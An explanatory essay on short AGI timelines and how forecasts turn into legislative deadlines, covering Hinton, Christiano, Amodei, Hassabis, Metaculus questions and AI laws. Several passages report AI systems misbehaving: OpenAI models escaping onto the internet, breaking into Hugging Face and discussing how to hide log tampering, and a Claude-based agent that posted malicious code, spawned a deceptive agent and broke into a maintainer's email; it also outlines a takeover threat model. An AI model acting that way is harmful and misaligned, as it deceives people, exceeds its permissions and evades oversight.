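# Short deadlines for AGI: why advocates say eighteen months, and how reliable such timelines are

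## What does it mean to say that eighteen months are left?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and a few argue that it already has. Some scientists, company heads and campaigners think it is so close, and so dangerous, that governments have only a year, eighteen months or three years to act.

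Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, took part in a discussion among European leaders in Dublin on November 13, 2026 (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). Before the meeting, he said he had been telling people that AI might outsmart them within ten years. Then he went to lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put it at maybe the next 18 months, which Hinton found frightening (Sanganee, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, 2026). The Danish tabloid B.T. ran the story under a headline that translates as "AI will kill us in three years." Hinton was talking about when machines may become cleverer than people, and the headline is about when AI will kill them, but a hurried reader could easily take the two for the same claim.

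### Three claims in one phrase

"Eighteen months left" can be an arrival forecast, a risk forecast or an action deadline. Here is an invented sentence of each kind, counting from December 2026:

- Arrival forecast: "By June 2028 some company will have an AI that can do any desk job as well as the people who do it now."
- Risk forecast: "There is a one in ten chance that, before June 2028, people lose control of an AI system and cannot get it back."
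- Action deadline: "Parliament must pass a licensing law for advanced AI by June 2028, or the law will come too late to help."

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. AGI could arrive on time, do desk jobs, and stay under its owners' control. The arrival forecast would then be right, though the chance of disaster may have been one in a thousand rather than one in ten. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at most office work could also escape its makers without being AGI.

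The action deadline is tied even more loosely to the date AGI arrives, because it also depends on how long the action takes. If AGI comes in 2031 and a new regulator needs three years to hire staff and write rules, then June 2028 is the right deadline even though AGI is still years away. If AGI does come in June 2028, the same three-year delay means that Parliament should have acted in 2025, and "eighteen months left" greatly overstated the time available. Some laws, such as a rule about who pays for damage caused by AI, have no such deadline because they can do some good whenever they pass.

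The claims also differ in how they could be shown to be wrong. People can check the arrival forecast on July 1, 2028, provided they agreed beforehand on what counts as AGI. The risk forecast is much harder to disprove, because even if the chance of disaster is one in ten, there will most likely be no disaster. Judging the action deadline requires knowing what a later law would have achieved, which is mostly guesswork.

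Hinton's remark, in these terms, is an arrival forecast, hedged with a "maybe" and passed on at second hand.

### The date depends on the definition

A forecast has to specify what kind of AI it is predicting. Besides AGI, the usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI." In January 2025 he described AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and thought it most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he compared its capabilities to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," which he expected "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. That is a higher bar than AGI as defined above, since most office work does not require genius-level ability.

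Both of Amodei's statements appear in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can see the cloud clearly and plan a route through it, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, they can argue for an hour about whether they are inside it yet. Superintelligence is the clear air above. Ord thinks AI has reached the misty part. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best models of the day already counted as AGI, and by that standard every AGI deadline has already passed. Ord would set the bar higher, but he grants that the matter is debatable.

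In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, Helen Toner mostly avoids the term for this reason. She prefers "human-level AI" because it sounds vague, so people naturally ask "human-level at what?"

The opposite approach is to pin the thing down. Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from its users, and Matthew Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote its main AGI question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, gives the four conditions in full. A single AI system must be able to:

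- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it, ask difficult questions and try to unmask it as a machine;
- assemble a model car (a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent) from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware;
- answer questions from a large multi-subject test set with at least 75 percent accuracy in every subject and 90 percent on average;
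- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, counting only its first answer.

The system also has to be unified, so that it could, for example, report on its progress while it builds the car. Without that rule, a developer could combine four specialist programs and call the result general. The question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates such a system, a developer credibly states that it has one, or a majority of a three-person committee (Barnett and two AI experts he chooses) votes that one exists.

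This definition is concrete, but it misses what most people want to know. The careers organization 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that it is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it includes the car task. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could transform scientific research and still fail for lack of dexterity. The definition is too loose because none of its four conditions involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

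Wording alone can move the date by years. Metaculus also has a question about the first "weakly general" AI, with easier conditions and no model car. In October 2025, that question stood at August 2027 and Barnett's at October 2033, a gap of six years between forecasts from crowds of similar size. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the researchers gave only a 20 percent chance by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. The respondents may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or they may have answered without much thought.

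For deadlines, Ord's own threshold seems more useful than any of these because he defines it by consequences. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before that point.

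### Why "might happen within eighteen months" is not a median

A forecast of when AGI will arrive, which people in the field call a timeline, is properly a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many possible dates. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The early tail is the smaller chance that it arrives much sooner.

In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a combined median of April 2030 for the four-condition AGI. They put a 25 percent chance on a date before October 10, 2026, about twenty months ahead, and another 25 percent on dates after April 2038. Using the same forecast, one advocate could have accurately told a minister that month, "There is a one in four chance of AGI within twenty months," while another could have said, "It will more likely than not take at least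 five years." The distribution is also lopsided, with the early quarter ending three and a half years before the median and the late quarter beginning eight years after it. This is because there is a limit to how soon AGI can arrive, but it could arrive decades later than expected.

Even people known for short timelines give wide ranges of possible dates. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI gets out of control within a few years. Forethought reports his later forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to after 2050.

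Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, which is helpful for legislators. It gives a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later still. If nothing had happened by January 2029 and Kokotajlo had learned nothing else in the meantime, he would remove the first 28 percent and spread it proportionally over the later periods. The chance for the term then starting would rise to 35/72, or just under half. His forecast would not have been refuted, but he would have a hard time explaining this to anyone who remembered only "2028." Ord remarks that academics hope people will hear a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the point after which they can complain.

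Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval starts three years out, which leaves less than a one in ten chance for the first eighteen months. Yet he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months. "It might happen within eighteen months" is therefore compatible with almost any median, and it becomes informative only when the speaker gives a probability. A 5 percent chance may well justify a law, but the case for the law then rests on how bad the outcome would be, and someone who hears "5 percent" as "probably" will feel misled later.

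### Short timelines used to be longer

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in April 2025 that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short timelines" thought very advanced AI might come in 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next 30. Even the first view was bold at the time. Toner cites a 2016 post in which it took 8,500 words to defend a better than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036.

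Today a short timeline means roughly one to five years, and many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to be the radical view. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a standard example of a long-timelines thinker, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, about twenty years away when Ord wrote.

The shift to a shorter deadline affects how older warnings should be read, and it also changed what people ask governments to do. Advocates used to argue that work should begin at once because safety research and international agreements might take decades. On that timescale, a delay of a few months made little difference. With eighteen months left, they ask governments to finish something in that time, so the legislature's calendar matters as much as the technology.

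### Two kinds of window

Advocates often say that a "window" is closing. John Kingdon gave the term a definite meaning in political science with his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which set out to explain why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, Kingdon pictures three separate streams of activity, and a policy window is an often brief chance to join them.

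The problem stream concerns which issues people come to see as the government's responsibility. *Why Was the Policy Idea on the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel*, a study of Kenyan health policy, says issues get noticed through statistics, crises or disasters ("focusing events"), and reports on how existing programs are doing. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone wants them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as carefully thought out, technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and changes of government.

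*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells Kingdon's first example, the creation of health maintenance organizations in the United States in the early 1970s. Congress had worried about health care for some time, and many solutions were circulating, but none quite fit. Then the head of one policy group proposed private, competing health insurers, and the problem and solution came together while the policy window was open. The solution had to exist already because attention tends to move on before anyone can design a policy from scratch. This is why Kingdon wrote, in a passage that the Commons Library reproduces, of advocates waiting to "push their pet solutions."

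Kingdon's window is political and opens and closes with attention. AI policy also has technical windows, which close once a capability exists. A law requiring a license to train a certain kind of model is of little use once someone has trained one and copies have spread. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on the AI policy community, warned of a "closing window of opportunity" in both senses. It said that political moods might shift and make progress harder, and that society might reach an inflection point in how it uses AI, after which the people hoping to steer it would have less influence.

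Unlike a political window, which may reopen after the next scandal or election, a technical window generally stays shut once it closes. Each policy has its own technical window, and some of these will close well before AGI.

Unfortunately, the events that open political windows often result from the same capabilities that close technical ones. Sanganee describes an incident, which Christiano treats as a first warning, in which OpenAI models got out onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face (an online community for AI developers), and discussed how to fool people into thinking they had not tampered with the logs. This is the kind of focusing event Kingdon had in mind, and it could happen only because the models already had these capabilities. Ord expects the same pattern on a larger scale. He thinks the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events happen, when there will be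 time only for "knee-jerk" responses.

An advocate who says "eighteen months" may therefore mean either kind of window. If she means that an election is coming and legislators will soon lose interest, she could be right even if AGI is forty years away.

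## Who has set short deadlines for AI policy, and on what grounds?

Four people have done much to put short deadlines before governments: Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run the AI laboratories Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano. Their statements differ a good deal, though news reports can make them sound like the same warning. At least one of the numbers seems to have been repeated from one person to another.

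### The laboratory heads

Anthropic told governments in October 2024 that they had about eighteen months to act. In a statement Anthropic published after the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and warned that "time is short." He based the warning on his "country of geniuses" forecast. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, measure security risks and track the effects on jobs. He set no dates for these steps, but he hoped governments would do better at the next summit.

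In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay written mainly for American policymakers, Amodei made his forecast conditional on scaling laws, the observed regularity that AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power. If these hold "for only a year or two longer," he wrote, powerful AI is likely. That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In January 2025 he had thought 2026 or 2027 most likely, so his expected date slipped by roughly a year in about a year and a half.

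He also worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, which implies that they should have taken those steps by mid-2025. He now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that fails, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane.

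Hassabis called for a standards body for advanced AI in mid-July 2026, as Deutscher reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He argued that AGI is close and that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives." This is a technical window that closes when AGI arrives, so a minister who wants to know how long it will stay open has to ask when that will be.

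### Christiano's percentages

Christiano talks mostly about risk. While at OpenAI he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." This was news partly because, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

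Christiano put the risk of disaster at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that the yearly risk is growing. If the first year passes safely, the chance of disaster in the following two is 11/96, or about 11.5 percent, which is nearly 6 percent a year. He called the numbers subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

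Two months later he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months." The quotations include no percentages. If he still held his September estimates, "high" meant about 15 percent and "meaningful" meant 4 percent or lower, though some of the audience probably imagined much larger numbers.

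### How Hinton got from ten years to eighteen months

Hinton's figures seem to fall steeply during 2026. On February 26 he told a Canadian Senate committee that most experts thought AI would become more intelligent than people within the next 20 years. The transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) shows he called this a "longer-term" threat. When a senator asked him about human extinction and what legislators should do, he talked about AI-designed viruses, corrupted elections and mass unemployment.

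In late May, at a conference in New York, Hinton predicted that AI would outdo the best mathematicians within a decade and might take up to 20 years to approach Einstein. Lichtenberg, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), adds that Hinton saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be roughly half a percent to one percent for any eighteen months. According to Semafor, he told the BBC in September that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate."

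A few days later, Hinton gave a much shorter deadline, warning that there was "perhaps one year" left to set limits, according to the Greek news report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026). He was speaking after a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for senators of both parties on September 16. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the other speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The computer-generated summary at the top of the Greek article gives Hinton's reason as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It adds that he proposed a law requiring off switches in advanced models, which Senator Rand Paul opposed for the sake of innovation.

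Then, just before the Dublin meeting in November, came the remark about having told people "ten years" until he heard Christiano say eighteen months.

The 20 years and the ten years are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, while the one year is a deadline for action. Hinton gave the senators that deadline in September, when by his own later account he was still telling people that AI might outsmart them within ten years. The two are consistent, because he could expect AI to take several years to surpass people and still believe that Congress had to act before the machines began improving themselves. His forecast seems to have moved only in November, and even then he reported Christiano's view and called it frightening without quite adopting it. He talked to Channel 4 News the following week, and Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026)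 reports that he thinks recursive self-improvement is close but gives no number of months.

Sanganee took Hinton's remark about eighteen months from the British newspaper The Telegraph, which had published it on November 12, and translated it into Danish. Christiano's September statement suggests that the figure originated earlier. He wrote that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was "extremely uncertain," ranging from several months to several years.

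Because the figures match, Christiano was probably passing on OpenAI's estimate to Hinton, though he may have offered a new one of his own in Toronto. If so, the claim changed along the way. OpenAI said only that one kind of work might be automated, whereas Hinton was talking about machines becoming cleverer than people. Christiano thinks the first could quickly lead to the second, though that is a further step with its own uncertainty. He expects that six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the whole period since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

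The "three years" in B.T.'s headline may have a similar origin. In September, Christiano estimated a 15 percent chance of losing control of AI within three years, after which "most people could die." If the headline drew on that estimate, it omitted the 15 percent probability.

The table sorts the main statements by kind.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Amodei, to governments after the Paris summit | "Country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Arrival forecast |
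| February 2026 | Hinton, to Canadian senators | Most experts expect AI smarter than people within 20 years | Arrival forecast, second-hand |
| June 2026 | Amodei, to US policymakers | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold a year or two longer | Arrival forecast with a condition |
| July 2026 | Hassabis, to the public | AGI is close, and people must act before it arrives | Action deadline tied to arrival |
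| September 2026 | Christiano, in a public statement | Loss of control: 4 percent within one year, 15 percent within three | Risk forecast |
| September 2026 | Hinton, after briefing US senators | Perhaps a year left to set limits | Action deadline |
| November 2026 | Christiano, at the Hinton Lectures | "High" risk of takeover within three years, "meaningful" risk within six to 12 months | Risk forecast |
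| November 2026 | Hinton, before the Dublin meeting | Had been saying ten years; Christiano says maybe 18 months | Arrival forecast, second-hand |

Only Hinton, in his warning after the Senate briefing, explicitly tells legislators how long they have. They have to infer the deadline from the other sources.

### The case for acting now

The argument for urgency has several premises, and a legislator can accept some without the others. The first is that very capable AI may come soon. People who say this seem sincere. Christiano gave up a reassuring view he had held for years, which is uncomfortable to do in public. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, laid out growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down, just as the company was describing how AI sped up its own research. But sincere forecasts can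 be wrong. Hinton told the Canadian senators that his 2016 prediction about AI and radiologists' jobs had not come true. Hospitals adopted the AI but also began interpreting many more images, so the radiologists kept their work.

However, the argument needs only a small chance of an early loss that nobody can undo, even if the median forecast is late. In Christiano's account, once AI does all AI research, each improvement produces more and better researchers, who make the next improvement sooner. This feedback might outweigh diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which may also teach them to evade control and hide what they have done. If the feedback produced superintelligence before anyone had solved these problems, he expects people would permanently lose control of it.

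In Toronto he gave an example of the behavior he has in mind. Field recounts that during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is alarming evidence that current models will deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the evaluators discovered it, and fooling one maintainer is much easier than holding out against people who know they are under attack.

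A legislator who thinks Christiano's estimate is ten times too high would still see a 0.4 percent chance of losing control within a year. No government would license a power station with a 0.4 percent yearly chance of killing most people. If the possible disaster is large enough, the legislator can therefore doubt the short timeline and still want the law.

This reasoning has two problems. First, multiplying a guess by an enormous loss gives an enormous number whatever the guess is, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the guess can be trusted. Second, the law has to reduce the particular risk that makes it urgent. Amodei's proposal would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, but the runaway research that worries Christiano would happen inside a company, before any release. A commenter under Christiano's statement raised this problem about OpenAI's safety committee,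 which can halt releases, and argued that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally. Amodei does want testers to look for automated research, but a test shortly before release could come too late.

The least controversial premise is that lawmaking is slow. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei says AI could go from a toy to the country of geniuses in that time. He concedes that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because using their powers hastily can do great harm.

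Advocates also argue that rules written after a disaster will be worse. Toby Ord fears "knee-jerk" responses, and Anthropic's October 2024 warning relied on the same idea. But early rules can be bad too. By Amodei's account, nobody knew before 2025 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law could easily have demanded useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a company following a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. He points out that a law is harder to revise than a voluntary policy. For these reasons, Anthropic first supported only transparency laws, and he still holds back from stricter measures that he thinks may become necessary later. Others draw more drastic conclusions from similar dates. Nikola Jurkovic,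 for example, has called for a pause within a year.

History doesn't clearly favor acting first, either. In 1958, Congress created the aviation agency that Amodei wants to copy, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing everyone aboard. Flying became very safe under rules, many of them written in response to accidents. That approach worked because each crash left society able to write better rules. Some AI disasters would too, and in those cases waiting for evidence might produce a better law. The argument against waiting is strong only for a disaster that leaves nobody able to legislate, so it depends on the premise about irreversible loss.

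Another argument is that legislators act only on what looks pressing. Amodei recalls that for years he and others could see where AI was heading, but policymakers looked at what it could do at the time and saw something more like the latest consumer app. By June 2026, he thought, visible risks and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to action. He called this a "window of opportunity," which in Kingdon's terms is a political window.

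This may well be true of legislators, but it isn't evidence of when AGI will arrive. It also gives advocates a reason to choose the early end of a range. Eighteen months fits inside a parliamentary term, while Christiano's "several months to several years" would make a poor headline and could be used by a minister to justify almost any schedule.

### Who gains from a short deadline?

Critics of the laboratories suspect that predicting AGI soon helps their business. If AGI is two years away, the companies building it may soon be worth vast sums, so investors have reason to buy in quickly. Kennedy wrote her piece just after Anthropic sold shares to the public. Investors bought them even though the company had yet to make a net profit and had committed a trillion dollars to infrastructure, and its chief executive was warning about biological weapons and human extinction. Paul Kedrosky, a partner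 at MK Ventures, explained their behavior by saying it felt like "the last plane out of Saigon," a last chance to make some money before things get bad.

The piece contains no evidence that the warnings raised the share price, and Kedrosky was describing a mood, tongue in cheek, when he suggested that fear helped to sell the shares. Companies that sell shares also have legal reasons to mention what might go wrong. Amodei reports that people in the AI industry blame public fear on bad marketing. He disagrees, saying that people worry because the risks are real. If his colleagues are right that fear hurts business, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon would be better advertising without a warning about extinction.

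The charge is more convincing about regulation. Anthropic published draft rules on testing AI models alongside Amodei's essay and promised "substantial financial backing" for them. A company that helps design a test is likely to pass it, and one that already has a large safety staff will find compliance cheaper than its rivals do. Amodei also asks for tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. None of this shows that the proposals are bad. The power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic, which could have asked for weaker rules.

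Legislators have more reason to be suspicious when companies use the same short date to justify carrying on. Kennedy summarizes Anthropic's position as an argument that it should plough ahead in case China gets there first. The closer AGI seems, the stronger that argument sounds. Hinton told her he was glad that Anthropic at least warns people, but he was not convinced by the argument about China. A company that believes in an eighteen-month deadline can thus ask for rules while explaining why it cannot stop, and persuading people that it cannot stop is worth a lot of money to it.

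Another complaint is that talk of takeover draws attention from the harms AI does now. This is a fair criticism of B.T.'s headline, but not of Hinton's Canadian testimony, where he dwelt on elections, unemployment and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, or of Amodei's essay, which has long sections on jobs and government surveillance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different objection. In a rebuttal to Hinton that Lichtenberg quotes, he says that AI researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. Lichtenberg concludes that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency goes away. That seems mistaken, because a program doesn't need an inner life to break into an email account or to automate AI research.

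When advocates of short deadlines are accused of self-interest, the usual reply is that people with nothing to gain give the same warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has harshly criticized the industry since. He told the Canadian senators not to believe technology lobbyists who claim that any regulation would stifle innovation. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting, resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he told a Senate subcommittee that he puts about a 50 percent chance on automated AI research by the end of 2028. That was 27 months away when he spoke, somewhat longer than OpenAI's eighteen months but not far from it.

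Christiano's case is harder to judge because he has joined the board of a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. He says he holds no OpenAI shares. In the comments under his statement, several people accused him of being too close to the company, and one resigned from a shared research community over it. He also confirmed there that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which restricted criticism of the company. If these ties affect what he says, they would more likely make him sound calmer. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he called alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, "a difficult technical problem," while on his own page he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

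So the warnings are not just marketing. People who have left the companies have little reason to repeat their sales pitch, and Kokotajlo gave up a job to speak more freely. They do have interests of their own. Kokotajlo runs a small nonprofit whose forecasts attract more attention if AGI is near, and people who resign over a danger are naturally the ones who believe in it most. But these motives are much weaker than the companies' need to pay for a trillion dollars of infrastructure.

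The reply is weaker for the date. Agreement among several people counts as evidence only if they reached their views separately, and Hinton says he got the eighteen months from Christiano. If Christiano got it from OpenAI, the number that frightened Hinton before Dublin came from a laboratory.

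## How does a forecast of AGI become a deadline for lawmakers?

To decide when to act, a minister who hears that AGI may be close needs a forecast, a view on how much risk of being late she will accept, and an estimate of how long her government takes to put rules into operation.

Suppose she wants rules working before AGI arrives. She starts by choosing q, the highest chance she will accept that AGI comes first. Next she looks in the forecast for t(q), the date by which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches q. Then she subtracts the lead time L, which runs from the start of work on the rules to the day they have effect:

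latest start = t(q) − L

The Metaculus forecast of February 2025, for example, put the chance of AGI by October 10, 2026 at 25 percent. A government that would accept a 25 percent risk of AGI arriving before its rules, and needed eighteen months to put them in place, had to start by April 10, 2025. That was two months after the forecast, even though the median date for AGI was five years away.

Here q is the chance that the rules come too late, not the chance of a disaster. If the minister thinks an unregulated arrival of AGI would end badly one time in ten, then accepting a q of 20 percent means accepting a 2 percent chance of a bad outcome. Two ministers who agree about when AGI will come can still set different deadlines because one is more afraid of it.

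### Working from a median

Most speakers give a median at best, so their listeners have to assume a shape for the rest of the forecast. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival stays constant for as long as AGI has not arrived, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. If T is the time until AGI arrives, the chance that it arrives within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is a rate that sets how quickly the chance builds up. With a median of five years, the formula must give one half at t = 5, so λ = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139. That works out at a 13 percent chance of arrival in each year that begins without AGI. Over eighteen months, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.139 × 1.5), or about 19 percent.

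Solving the formula for time gives t(q) = −ln(1 − q) / λ. If the minister will accept a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives before the rules are working, then t(q) = 0.223 / 0.139, which is about 1.6 years, or nineteen months. Someone who says that rules must be working within eighteen months may therefore think there is an even chance that AGI is more than five years away.

Here is the same calculation for three medians, counting from December 2026. The last column assumes rules that take effect eighteen months after a law passes.

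| Median | λ | Chance of AGI within 18 months | Time until the chance reaches 20% | Latest date to pass the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.347 | 41% | 8 months | 10 months ago |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 19% | 19 months | in about 6 weeks |
| 10 years | 0.069 | 10% | 39 months | in 21 months |

The deadline depends heavily on q. Someone with a ten-year median who will accept only a 10 percent risk also needs working rules in about eighteen months. Raising the median from five years to seven lowers the chance of AGI within eighteen months only from 19 percent to 14.

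The constant-chance assumption is convenient, but it implies that if five years pass without AGI, the median is still five years away. Real forecasters would learn something from the wait. The assumption also ignores the order in which things have to happen. If AGI depends on automating AI research first, the chance may be low until some laboratory manages that and much higher afterward.

Actual forecasts depart from the assumption of a constant chance in both directions. With Toby Ord's median of 2038, a constant chance would give AGI a 16 percent probability of arriving in the first three years, but he gives it about 10 percent. With the Metaculus forecasters' median, a constant chance would bring the probability to 25 percent after 26 months, but their own forecast reached it after 20. For a law that needs 18 months, that difference cuts the time left to get started from eight months to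 two. It is therefore much better to ask an advocate for the early part of the forecast than to reconstruct it from the median.

### How long rules take

Lead times are easier to check than forecasts because laws have dates in them. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose AI, which cover the large models most relevant to AGI, began to apply in August 2025. Enforcement of those rules began a year later.

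The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU moved the date to December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The rules for high-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, will now apply from August 2028. An earlier European Commission timetable had the whole law rolled out by August 2027, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a last date of December 31, 2030, for AI in some of the EU's own large computer systems.

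Even the postponement was slow. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the old deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one purpose was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed before their duties began. This seems reasonable, but it means L can grow after a law has passed, because somebody still has to write the standards. The first high-risk rules will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

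Illinois moved faster, with Governor J.B. Pritzker signing SB 315 on July 6, 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its requirements. Developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, but only from January 1, 2028. That is almost eighteen months after the signing, and the audit itself will take more time. The state agency's first public report on incidents is due in 2029. Illinois had a head start, since its legislators could borrow much of the text from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

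Three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft soon followed. One of them, Don Beyer, says Congress must act swiftly and get it right (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three serious bills but say its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would not start for eighteen months.

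The exception is an emergency power to halt dangerous models, which the Commerce Secretary would get almost immediately. This power can start sooner than inspections because an official can sign an order on the first day, without first hiring inspectors and setting standards. But for more than a year, the Secretary might have to decide which models to halt without the evaluators the bill is meant to provide.

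The eighteen months also don't include the time it takes to pass the bill. The rival FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong forum post, calls fast for Congress on any subject. Before that, according to the legal research group LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill, and he found Lori Trahan. By early December, Trahan had revised the bill, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version and Congress had not passed it.

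Voluntary promises can take effect much sooner. In September 2026, six companies signed an AI accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But the accord isn't binding, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

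For each lead time, the table shows the chance that AGI would arrive before a government measure adopted today took effect, assuming the chance of arrival stays constant over time.

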